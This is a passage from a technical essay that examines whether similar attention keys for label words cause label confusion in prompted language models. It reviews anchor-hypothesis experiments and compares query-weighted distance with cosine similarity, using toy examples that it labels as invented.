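# Label key similarity in attention as an explanation of label confusion in prompted language models

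## How a prompted model classifies text, and how attention works

A large language model can sort text into categories without being trained on the task. The user writes a prompt that contains the text and, usually, the names of the categories, and the model continues the prompt with one of those names. The model confuses some pairs of categories more than others. It might separate questions about people from questions about places quite well but mix up questions that ask for a description with questions that ask for an entity. Failure to tell two particular categories apart is called label confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Label Words are Anchors* that it happens when the model's attention layers hold similar key vectors for the two category names. Key vectors are part of attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position in a text to another inside the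 model. In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2025) found no significant correlation between key similarity and label confusion in prompts without worked examples.

### Two prompts for one task

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that prompting relies only on these probabilities, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer a probable continuation of a question. For classification, the prompt ends where a category name is the natural next word.

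Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. A few-shot prompt gives the model some labelled examples, or demonstrations, before the text to classify. With the template that Wang and colleagues used for this kind of task, it looks like this:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: **Positive**
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: **Negative**
>
> Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: ← *target position*

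A zero-shot prompt gives instructions, and usually a list of options, but no labelled examples. The following one adapts the wording of Li and colleagues to film reviews:

> Detect the sentiment of the review. There are 2 options: "**positive**" and "**negative**". Now complete the following example. Review: The jokes fall flat. Sentiment: ← *target position*

The words in bold are the label words, which stand for the categories in the prompt and in the answer. Together they make up the label set. The arrow, which is not part of either prompt, marks the target position. This is the last token of the prompt, a colon in both cases, and the model predicts its answer from the vector it computes there.

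The prompt writer chooses the label words, and some tasks have many reasonable choices. Li and colleagues worked mainly on stance classification, where the model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Both "support, deny" and "agree, disagree" are sensible label sets for this task.

### One attention head

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step that adds information from other positions to a token's vector. Without it, the vector at the final colon would contain no information about the review.

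A layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the equations for one head. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares a position's query with the keys of other positions, which determines how much each of them contributes. The value is the content that a position contributes.

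Write q for the query at the target position, kᵢ for the key at position i, and d for the number of components in each. The attention weight that the target position gives to position i is

A(q, i) = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

The dot product q·kᵢ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching components. The sum in the denominator runs over every position that the target position can attend to. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer architecture, added the division by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push softmax into a region where training makes very little progress.

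The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results: Σᵢ A(q, i)vᵢ. A position with a weight near zero therefore contributes almost nothing to the sum.

As an example with invented numbers, let d be 4, so that √d is 2, and let the query at the final colon of the few-shot prompt be (2, 1, 0, 1). Suppose the exponentiated scores of all the other tokens add up to 38.0.

| Position | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √d | Exponentiated | Attention weight |
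|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| "Negative" | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.55 |
| All other tokens | – | – | – | 38.0 | 0.38 |

The difference between the two dot products, 8 − 4 = 4, is the attention-score gap between the labels. It sets the ratio of their weights at exp(4/2), or about 7.4 to 1. The other tokens don't affect that ratio because if they drew more attention, both label weights would shrink by the same factor.

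If an enthusiastic review replaces the last one, the query might become (0, 1, 2, 1), while the keys stay the same. "Positive" now has a dot product of 6 and "Negative" one of 4, so the gap has changed sign. If the other tokens still add up to 38.0, the weights are 0.31 and 0.11. In this toy head, the attention follows the sentiment of the review. This doesn't establish that a real model answers "Negative" because a head attends to "Negative", since the weight determines only how much of the value vector reaches the target position, and later layers can use it in many ways.

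Real models have many such heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight in each layer, and each key had 64 components. Today's models have from a dozen to about a hundred layers. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads, projects them back to the original size and adds the result to the vector already at that position. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the vector. The next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the updated vectors.

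A label word has a separate key for each attention head in each layer. GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Wang and colleagues used for most of their work, has 48 layers, so the word "Positive" in a prompt has many keys. (Some newer models, such as Llama 3, share keys between heads and rotate them according to position, which complicates any comparison.) Only the first layer computes its keys from the token without its context. In later layers, the key reflects the information attention has already brought to that position, which depends on where the word appears in the prompt.

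### Which text can reach a label word

GPT2-XL and Llama 3 are decoder-only models, in which each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions but not to later ones. The software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Because this happens in every layer, later tokens cannot affect a position indirectly either. Ok and Lee (2026) state formally in *Lost in the Prompt Order* that the vector at position t is a function only of tokens 1 to t.

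In the few-shot prompt, "Positive" comes after its review, so its vector can carry information about a warm and funny film. "Negative" comes after both demonstrations, so its vector can carry information about both. Neither vector can carry information about the jokes that fall flat, because that review comes later. Wang and colleagues made use of this. They computed the vectors for the label words and the surrounding format words once, stored them, and reused them for new inputs in place of the full demonstrations. For a fixed set of demonstrations, the label keys are therefore the same whatever text the model has to classify, and only the queries change.

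In the zero-shot prompt, the label words' keys can reflect much less context. Only the instruction comes before "positive", and only the instruction and the word "positive" come before "negative". The prompt contains no examples, and the review comes after the list of labels, so the keys can reflect the words themselves, the wording of the instruction and the order of the options, but no evidence about how the categories apply to actual reviews.

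The model can still do the task because the target position comes last and can attend to both the list and the review. Ok and Lee say the model compares the options with the evidence only at that final step. This seems too strict, since the review's tokens also come after the list and can attend to its label words.

Still, the order matters in practice. Ok and Lee gave 21 decoder-only models multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage before the question and options, and 54.5% with the passage after them. The models could reproduce the options word for word about equally well in both orders (93.5% and 94.7%), so forgetting does not explain the drop. Adding a second copy of the options after the passage, where their tokens can attend to it, recovered 8.2 points of accuracy.

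It is less clear how far this applies to label words. The options in a reading test are often specific statements that the model has to check against the passage, whereas a label word like "positive" has a familiar meaning even without a review. Li and colleagues put the label options before the text, and Llama 3 still reached a macro-F1 of 0.87 on one stance dataset with its best label set. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight, however rare it is.) Label words can evidently work well enough even when they carry no information about the input.

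Flan-T5, the other main model family in Li and colleagues' experiments, is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder reads the prompt without the restriction on later tokens, so its representations of the label words can depend on the review even when the review comes after them. A separate decoder then writes the answer, comparing its queries with keys computed from the encoder's output. In Ok and Lee's tests, the order of passage and options made a difference of 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 family and 14.7 points for the decoder-only models. The encoder's access to later tokens matters quite a lot for a study of label keys. When the options come first, Llama 3 has the same label keys for every review, while the label keys that Flan-T5's decoder attends to can change from one review to the next.

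### Confusion and preference

A model can also do badly because it favours one label whatever the text. Li and colleagues found that Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time when the options for a set of social media posts were "support, deny, neither", and that Llama 3 gave "con" far too often when the options for a news dataset were "pro, con, neutral". This constant preference is easy to mistake for label confusion.

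A confusion matrix, which counts a model's answers for each true category, shows the difference. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, two models each classify 300 questions, 100 of each type.

| True category | Model A: person | Model A: entity | Model A: description | Model B: person | Model B: entity | Model B: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 40 | 5 |
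| Entity | 5 | 55 | 40 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Description | 5 | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55 |

Both models get 200 questions right, and both label 40 of the description questions as "entity". Model A labels entity questions as "description" just as often and makes few mistakes on questions about people, so it confuses entity with description. Model B answers "entity" too often for all types of question. The two models have identical description rows, so only the other rows show the difference between them.

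Counting answers is therefore a risky way to measure confusion, and Wang and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the score separates the classes perfectly.

For each pair of categories, they took the test questions that belonged to either category, rescaled the model's probabilities for the two labels to sum to 1, and computed the AUC of the result. Suppose a model gives "entity" a probability of 0.95 and 0.90 on two entity questions, and 0.80 and 0.60 on two description questions. It answers "entity" all four times, but both entity questions rank above both description questions, so the AUC is 1 and the errors come entirely from a preference for "entity". If the probabilities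 were instead 0.7 and 0.4 for the entity questions and 0.6 and 0.3 for the description questions, only three of the four entity-description pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would be 0.75. A preference that raises one label's probability without changing the order of the texts does not affect the AUC, but a preference that is strong on some texts and weak on others can lower it.

Li and colleagues tested whether label sets with some internal property, such as similar keys, also give worse classification. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values of two quantities with their ranks and measures how well the two orderings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities were unrelated. Li and colleagues counted a result as significant when the p-value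 was below 0.05.

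## The proposal that similar label keys cause label confusion

The proposal about confusion builds on a broader account of few-shot prompts, the anchor hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the label words in the demonstrations collect information in the early layers and supply it to the target position in later ones. Wang and colleagues used this hypothesis and the attention formula to propose an explanation of the model's mistakes. The table sets out their argument in five steps.

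| Step | Claim | Evidence from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In early layers, label words collect information from the demonstrations | Intervention: they stopped label words from attending to earlier text |
| 2 | In later layers, the target position reads this information from the label words | Gradient estimates, and an intervention that replaced the demonstrations with stored vectors |
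| 3 | The label that gets more attention tends to be the answer | Correlation |
| 4 | Two labels with similar keys get similar attention | Derived from the attention formula |
| 5 | The model therefore confuses the two labels | Inferred, then compared with one model's errors on one dataset |

The argument holds only if step 3 is more than a correlation. If the model reached its answer in some other way and its attention only reflected that answer, it could still tell apart two labels that have similar keys and get similar attention.

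Most of the experiments used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The four datasets were SST-2 (film reviews, two labels), TREC (questions sorted by the type of answer they ask for, six labels), AGNews (news articles sorted by topic, four labels) and EmoContext (dialogues sorted by emotion, four labels). Each prompt contained one demonstration per label, in random order, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

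Neither model was good at these tasks. Average accuracy was 51.9% for GPT2-XL and 56.8% for GPT-J, and GPT2-XL's 15.4% on EmoContext was worse than guessing. The experiments therefore describe how fairly weak classifiers arrive at their answers. This doesn't undermine a theory about errors, but it makes it important to check the results in better models.

### Which connections matter

Wang and colleagues began by estimating which connections between positions affect the answer. They used a saliency score, which for positions i and j in one layer is

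I(i, j) = Σₕ |Aₕ(i, j) · ∂L/∂Aₕ(i, j)|

Here Aₕ(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives position j in head h. L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The derivative measures how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and multiplying it by the weight gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. Because of the absolute value, a connection that raises the loss can score as high as one that lowers it.

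They then averaged the scores over three groups of connections:

- S_wp covers the connections from earlier words to label words.
- S_pq covers the connections from label words to the target position.
- S_ww covers all other pairs of words.

In the early layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low. In the deep layers, S_pq was larger than both S_wp and S_ww. S_wp and S_pq were usually larger than S_ww.

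The finding that S_pq is higher than S_ww is weak evidence. An AGNews prompt had about 190 tokens on average, so S_pq averaged over four connections and S_ww over more than 17,000, most of them between words that have little to do with each other. S_ww also includes the connections from the text being classified to the target position. Some of these probably matter a lot, but they have little effect on such a large average. The scores therefore can't establish that the target position depends more on the label words than on the text. The shift from S_wp to S_pq is better evidence, because it compares the same connections at different depths.

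### Cutting label words off from earlier text

To test step 1, Wang and colleagues set the attention weights from each label word to all earlier positions to zero in every head of the first five layers, so a label word could not receive information from its demonstration in those layers. For comparison, they did the same in the last five layers.

Two scores measured how much the output changed. Label loyalty is the share of texts for which the model gives the same label as before. Word loyalty uses lists of the five most probable next words before and after the cut. It is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with four words in common score 4/6, or 67%.

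| Model | Layers cut | Label loyalty | Word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | First 5 | 44.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT2-XL | Last 5 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-J | First 5 | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-J | Last 5 | 99.0% | 97.8% |

A model that picked labels at random would match the original answers about 29% of the time on these four datasets, so the early cut left GPT2-XL with only a little of its original behaviour. The word loyalty of 6.3% means the two lists shared less than one word on average. But if the cut had only removed information about which texts go with which label, the label words should still have been among the most probable next words, so the damage to GPT2-XL was evidently wider.

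The last five layers are also a weak comparison. A change to a label word in the final layer cannot affect the answer, because no later layer uses it, and a change slightly earlier has only a few layers to take effect. Loyalty should therefore be close to 100% here even if label words continue to collect information until the end.

Wang and colleagues used a better control in a check with LLaMA-33B. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" in SST-2 with "A" and "B" and gave eight demonstrations per category. GPT2-XL and GPT-J were close to guessing with these labels, but LLaMA-33B reached 83.0%. Cutting off the label words in the first five layers had a larger effect than cutting off other words chosen at random, so the effect doesn't come from cutting off just any words. The arbitrary labels also make the test usefully harder, because the model can learn that "A" stands for a favourable review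 only from the demonstrations, whereas it already learned the meaning of "positive" in training.

An experiment with stored vectors provides evidence for steps 1 and 2 together. When Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with the stored vectors of the label and format words, GPT2-XL gave the same label as with the full demonstrations for 79% of texts, and GPT-J did so for 89%. The figures were 51% and 53% with the same words as plain text, and 44% and 48% with an equal number of stored vectors from random positions. The vectors at the label and format words therefore contain information about the demonstrations that the words alone do not.

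This result doesn't separate the effect of the label words from that of format words such as "Sentiment:", and in preliminary tests the label vectors alone were not enough. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They tested four Llama-type models with 3 to 33 billion parameters on six classification datasets, and always let the text being classified attend to the label words. When they stopped it from attending to template words such as "Article:" and "Answer:", average accuracy fell by 24 to 38 points, depending on the model. When they blocked the content words of the demonstrations instead, average accuracy changed by at most 2 points. So the models get the content of the demonstrations indirectly, as the anchor hypothesis requires, but not only through the label words.

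In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-7B learn an arbitrary rule from demonstrations, which was to answer 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. They then used patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run, to copy the vectors at the answer positions from a run with real demonstrations into a run with different strings and random answers. In the simpler version of the task, accuracy after patching was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the real demonstrations and 0.50 for guessing. The vectors at the answer positions alone thus restored more than half of the accuracy gained over guessing from the real demonstrations.

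It is less certain that the collecting happens in early layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used patching to trace how three newer models, with 28 or 36 layers, classify sentences with arbitrary labels. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the category of each demonstration into the vector of its label word, and heads in the upper layers read it from there. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. Over roughly the first 28 layers, the model builds up an encoding of each text at the token just before the label, usually a colon. Copying to the label word increases after that.

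Both studies support the order that Wang and colleagues proposed, in which label words collect information before the target position reads it. But in these models the collecting happens mostly in the middle layers. GPT2-XL may work differently, or the cut in its first five layers may have disrupted earlier preparation that the collecting depends on, and the loyalty scores can't show which explanation is right.

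### Does attention to a label decide the answer?

For step 3, Wang and colleagues treated attention as a classifier. In each layer, they summed the attention weights over all heads and used the target position's total weight on each label word as the score for that label. They then computed the AUC of these scores against the label the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

Averaged over the four datasets, the AUC was about 0.8 in the deep layers of both models. Roughly speaking, if the model labels one review "Positive" and another "Negative", it gives the word "Positive" more attention for the first review than for the second about four times out of five. Results were similar with two demonstrations per category, where Wang and colleagues summed the attention to all label words in the same category. In LLaMA-33B with the labels "A" and "B", attention was again more closely related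 to the answer in the deep layers.

They also added up, layer by layer, the amount by which the AUC exceeded 0.5, and expressed the running total as a share of the total for all layers. This share stayed near zero in the first few layers and rose mainly in the middle and later ones. They concluded that the model makes its decision mainly in deep layers. The running total isn't enough to establish this, because it is calculated only from the AUCs and doesn't measure how much any layer contributes to the answer.

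An AUC of 0.8 could also arise if the model's answer determined its attention. By the deep layers, the vector at the target position may already encode "Negative". The heads compute their queries from this vector, so a query might match the word "Negative" only because the model is about to output it. Ruling this out requires changing the attention and checking whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues did this only indirectly, with anchor re-weighting, a training method that rescales the attention to label words.

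Later researchers changed attention directly. In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Mistral-7B and unrelated label words such as "far" and "boo". Performance dropped by 90% when they swapped attention scores between the labels in the roughly 5% of attention heads that most influenced the answer. Cho and colleagues blocked attention from the target position to the label words in all layers of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy with four demonstrations fell by 10.2 points, from 68.6%, while blocking an equal number of random connections changed it by about 0.1 points or less.

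These results make it unlikely that attention to label words is only a by-product of the answer. The swap and the block differ a lot in the size of their effects, but the swap directs the heads to the wrong label, whereas the block only removes the label information, which the model can partly do without when the label words are ordinary. Llama 3 8B was still 7.7 points more accurate with the block than with no demonstrations, so the demonstrations must also help in some way that doesn't depend on the blocked attention.

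Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues added up the attention of all heads before comparing it with the answer. Each head has its own queries and keys, so the sum doesn't correspond to any single comparison between a query and a key. The sum can also hide differences between the labels' weights within each head. If one head gives "Positive" a weight of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.25, both labels total 0.35, although each head clearly distinguishes between them.

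In Llama 3 70B, Cho and colleagues found that attention averaged over all heads favoured the correct labels only slightly, while some individual heads favoured them strongly. More than half of the heads that attended heavily to label words did not pick out the correct ones. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that lower the probability of whichever label the model saw last. So a head's attention to a label may not raise that label's probability.

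An AUC of 0.8 is quite impressive for such a crude total. But it is evidence about the whole layer, and the next step of the argument is about single heads.

### Key differences as classifier weights

To connect attention with keys, Wang and colleagues described the model as a weighted combination of many small classifiers, one for each head in each layer. They approximated the output of each classifier by the head's attention to the label words:

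Pr(label i) ≈ A(q, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the position of label word i. Since the attention-score gap sets the ratio of two labels' weights, comparing each label with the last one, C, gives

log [A(q, pᵢ) / A(q, p_C)] = (kᵢ − k_C)·q/√d

This has nearly the form of logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier that computes the log odds of two classes as β₀ + β·x. Here x is a vector of features describing the input, and the weights β and the constant β₀ come from training. In the attention head, the scaled query q/√d takes the place of x, and the difference between the two label keys takes the place of β. The head has no equivalent of the constant β₀, so anchor re-weighting adds one.

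The label keys of a decoder-only model don't depend on the text being classified, so the demonstrations set the classifier's weights and each new text provides only the features. This is an appealing account of how a model can learn a task from a prompt without any change to its parameters.

The formula also simplifies the model considerably by leaving out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and every route to the answer that bypasses the label words, including those through the template words, which Bai and colleagues found very important. It includes weights for the individual heads, but Wang and colleagues did not estimate them.

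Step 4 follows directly within a single head. The earlier toy head had the key (1, 1, 2, 1) for "Positive" and (3, 1, 1, 1) for "Negative", a difference of (2, 0, −1, 0). The table shows how the attention changes as the key for "Negative" moves closer to the key for "Positive".

| "Negative" key minus "Positive" key | Attention ratio, "Negative" to "Positive": dismissive review | Attention ratio, "Negative" to "Positive": enthusiastic review |
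|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −1, 0) | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0, −0.25, 0) | 1.6 | 0.78 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

If the two labels' keys are identical, the head gives both labels the same attention regardless of the review's content. If the keys are close but not identical, the ratio of the two attention weights stays near 1 unless the query has a large component along the difference between the keys.

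### From similar attention to confusion

Step 5 needs an assumption beyond the arithmetic. With the closer keys in the middle row of the table, the head still attends more to "Negative" for the dismissive review and more to "Positive" for the enthusiastic one. The difference is smaller, but later layers could amplify it. Wang and colleagues measured confusion by AUC, and the AUC of this head's attention would be just as high as before, since shrinking all the gaps by the same factor doesn't change how the reviews rank. Close keys can therefore cause confusion in their sense only if something obscures the small difference, such as the output of other heads or features of the text unrelated to its category. That assumption is quite plausible in a model with hundreds of heads.

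A model can also confuse labels whose keys are different. If it forms similar queries for questions about entities and questions that ask for a description, it will mix up the two types however far apart their label keys are. Similarly, a logistic regression with good weights still fails if the features are the same for both classes.

Similar keys might be a symptom of label confusion rather than its cause. According to step 1, a label word's vector reflects the demonstration before it. If the model represents two kinds of question in much the same way, the vectors of the two label words will contain similar information, which may make their keys similar. The anchor hypothesis is compatible with both possibilities, so the evidence for its first two steps can't show which is correct.

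Wang and colleagues were fairly cautious about this last step, writing only that errors "may arise from indistinguishable anchor representations". To test this, they measured the distance between label keys, giving most weight to the directions in which queries vary, and compared it with GPT2-XL's actual confusion between TREC question types.

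## What it means for two label keys to be similar

Which labels count as close depends on how the similarity of their keys is measured. The test on zero-shot prompts used cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two keys, whereas Wang and colleagues used a distance that also depends on the queries. The two measures can rank the same pairs of labels in opposite orders, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

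### The query-weighted distance

Wang and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed, ran the model on many texts and recorded the query at the target position for each one. They then took four steps:

1. Subtract the mean query from every query, which leaves only the variation between texts.
2. Find the direction in which these centred queries vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there are M directions. Statisticians call this principal component analysis.
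3. Project each label key onto every direction, and multiply the result by the standard deviation of the queries along that direction.
4. Take the straight-line distance between two labels' results, and divide it by the largest distance for any pair of labels.

Call the directions v₁ to v_M and the standard deviations σ₁ to σ_M. Before the division in step 4, the distance between labels i and j is

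D(i, j) = √[Σₘ σₘ² (vₘ·(kᵢ − kⱼ))²]

Differences between the keys add a lot to this distance in directions where the queries vary strongly, and almost nothing in directions where the queries are nearly constant.

The final division puts every pair on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most distant pair, so the distances are relative to one label set. If all 15 pairs of the six TREC labels were ten times closer together, the normalised distances would stay the same. A task with two labels has only one pair, whose normalised distance is always 1, so comparing "support, deny" with "agree, disagree" requires D itself.

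### What the distance measures

Wang and colleagues presented the weighting as a way to account for the distribution of queries. It also has an exact meaning that follows from their definitions, though they did not state it.

Suppose M is large enough to include every direction, and write Δ for kᵢ − kⱼ. Each query is the mean query q̄ plus its own deviation from the mean, and the deviation is a sum of components along the directions: Σₘ aₘvₘ. The attention-score gap between the two labels is therefore

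q·Δ = q̄·Δ + Σₘ aₘ(vₘ·Δ)

The first term is the same for every text, so it adds nothing to the variance. In the second term, each aₘ has variance σₘ², and principal component analysis chooses the directions so that the components are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, which gives

Var(q·Δ) = Σₘ σₘ² (vₘ·Δ)² = D(i, j)²

So D is the standard deviation of the attention-score gap across texts. The derivation requires the label keys to stay the same from text to text, as they do in a decoder-only model with fixed demonstrations.

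The toy head from earlier confirms this. Its label keys differ by (2, 0, −1, 0), and the gap was 4 for the dismissive review and −2 for the enthusiastic one, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 3. The measure gives the same standard deviation. Subtracting the mean query (1, 1, 1, 1) from the two queries leaves (1, 0, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0), so the queries vary only along v₁ = (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, with a standard deviation of √2. The key difference has a projection of 3/√2 onto v₁, and multiplying this by √2 gives 3.

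If M is smaller, D² includes only the variance along the chosen directions, so it can be too low but never too high. Wang and colleagues tried six values of M between 5 and 200, got similar results and settled on 10.

The distance D also affects how much the ratio of two labels' attention weights varies between texts. The logarithm of that ratio is the gap divided by √d, and √d is 8 for a key with 64 components. If D is 4, a text whose gap is one standard deviation above the average has a weight ratio about 1.65 times the typical one. If D is 0.4, the factor is 1.05, so the head divides its attention between the two labels in nearly the same way for every text.

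### What a distance can't show about confusion

A small D means that one head's preference between two labels hardly changes with the input. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model confuses the labels, and a large D doesn't mean that the head distinguishes the categories. The table gives invented attention-score gaps between "Entity" and "Description" in four heads, for two questions of each type.

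| Head | Gap, entity questions | Gap, description questions | Standard deviation (D) | AUC of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | −3, −3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.3, 5.3 | 4.7, 4.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Heads 1 and 2 have the same distance between their label keys, but the gap in head 2 is unrelated to the type of question. It might depend on the question's length or on whether the question begins with "What". The distance in head 3 is a tenth of the distance in head 2, but head 3 still ranks every question correctly.

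The variance of the gap has two parts, and they have opposite effects on classification. For two equally common categories with average gaps μ₁ and μ₂, it is

D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4 + average variance within the categories

A larger first part makes the categories easier to separate, while a larger second part, the variation within categories, makes this harder because it spreads out the gaps of texts in the same category. The query-weighted distance grows with both parts, so it can predict confusion only if they tend to rise and fall together, or if the variation within categories is fairly similar for all pairs of labels.

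With more than two categories, another mismatch arises because Wang and colleagues computed the directions from the queries of all the texts, but their confusion score for a pair uses only texts from those two categories. Suppose a task has six equally common categories, and the gap between "Entity" and "Description" is 6 for questions about numbers and 0 for all others. D is then about 2.2, although the gap is 0 for every question used in the pair's confusion score.

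Head 4 attends much more to "Entity" than to other labels for every question. This constant bias is the term q̄·Δ, which step 1 removes along with the mean query. This is correct here because a constant bias is not label confusion.

In practice, the mean query can make up most of each query. *TriAttention* (2026), a study of how to shorten the list of stored keys, reports that queries and keys in recent models cluster tightly around fixed centres away from zero. The study divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors, which gives 1 when they all point the same way. This ratio was above 0.95 in about 90% of the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, with nearly identical results for mathematics, code and chat. If all queries had the same length, a ratio of 0.95 would mean that the mean accounts for about 90% of their squared length and variation between them for the other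 10%. A distance based on uncentred queries would then mostly measure how strongly each head favours one label regardless of the text.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two keys is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢ·kⱼ / (|kᵢ||kⱼ|)

The cosine similarity of two label keys is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is easy to compute and needs only the label keys. But attention depends on dot products between keys and queries, and the cosine between two keys doesn't determine those.

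Even a perfect cosine doesn't guarantee that two labels get similar attention, partly because their keys can differ in length. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1, but a query of (2, 0) gives them dot products of 2 and 6. The problem would be smaller in a model that normalises its keys. If all keys have the same length, cosine similarity and straight-line distance rank pairs identically. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) compares normalising keys with the more common design, which normalises the token vectors before the head computes keys from them. GPT2-XL and Llama 3 use the more common design, so their keys can differ in length.

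Direction causes more trouble. For example, an attention head might have two-dimensional queries and keys, with uncorrelated query components whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.1. Three labels have the keys A = (1, 5), B = (−1, 5) and C = (1, −5).

A and B share a large second component, so their cosine is (−1 + 25)/26, or 0.92, which makes them nearly identical by this measure. A and C have opposite second components and a cosine of −0.92, so they count as nearly opposite.

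The query-weighted distance scales the first component of each key by 2 and the second by 0.1, so the keys become (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The distance from A to B is then 4 and the distance from A to C is 1, so A is closer to C than to B, the reverse of the cosine ranking. The large second component matters little because the queries are nearly constant along that axis. The difference between the head's attention scores for A and B therefore changes considerably from text to text, while the difference between its scores for A and C is nearly fixed.

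### Changes to the keys that leave attention the same

If we subtract the vector (0, 5) from every key in the prompt, including those of the other tokens, every attention weight stays the same, but A becomes (1, 0), B becomes (−1, 0), and their cosine falls from 0.92 to −1. The weights stay the same because, for a given query, the subtraction changes every dot product by the same amount. This multiplies all the exponentials in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their total.

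*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves this invariance for the key bias, a learned vector that many models add to every key. Namazifar et al. also tested it by setting the key biases of fine-tuned RoBERTa-large models to random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2 stayed at 96.44%, whereas doing the same to the query biases reduced it to 70.07%. They also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch with and without key biases, and the average test loss was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without them.

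GPT2-XL has key biases too. They don't affect the output, so training didn't push them towards any particular value, yet they affect the cosine between every pair of label keys. Leaving out the biases, as Llama 3 does, doesn't remove the problem, because a head can still add the same vector to every key if the token vectors have a constant component. Menary and colleagues note that such a component can act as a bias term.

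Shared components are large in several models. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, examined Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B on text from Wikipedia. Before these models encode position in their keys, the cosine between two keys in the same head is generally close to 1, whatever the tokens. In Llama 3, a single direction accounts on average for over 75% of the total squared length of the keys or queries in a head, and for nearly all of it in some heads. If two keys of equal length share a component that makes up 75% of their squared length and have nothing else in common, their cosine is 0.75. A high cosine between the keys for "support" and "deny" may therefore be due to a component that most keys in the head share, rather than to anything specific to the two words.

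Subtracting the average key first would remove much of the shared component, but the average has to come from more tokens than the two labels. Subtracting the average of only two different keys always leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, as happened to A and B above.

There is a second kind of change that attention doesn't register. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix P, and every key by the transpose of its inverse, P⁻ᵀ. The dot products stay the same, because the two matrices cancel:

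(Pq)·(P⁻ᵀk) = qᵀPᵀP⁻ᵀk = q·k

In the example, P might multiply the second component of the queries by 50. P⁻ᵀ then divides the second component of the keys by 50, and the original keys become A = (1, 0.1), B = (−1, 0.1) and C = (1, −0.1).

| Pair | Query-weighted distance | Cosine, original keys | Cosine after subtracting (0, 5) | Cosine after rescaling by P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.92 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
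| A and C | 1 | −0.92 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

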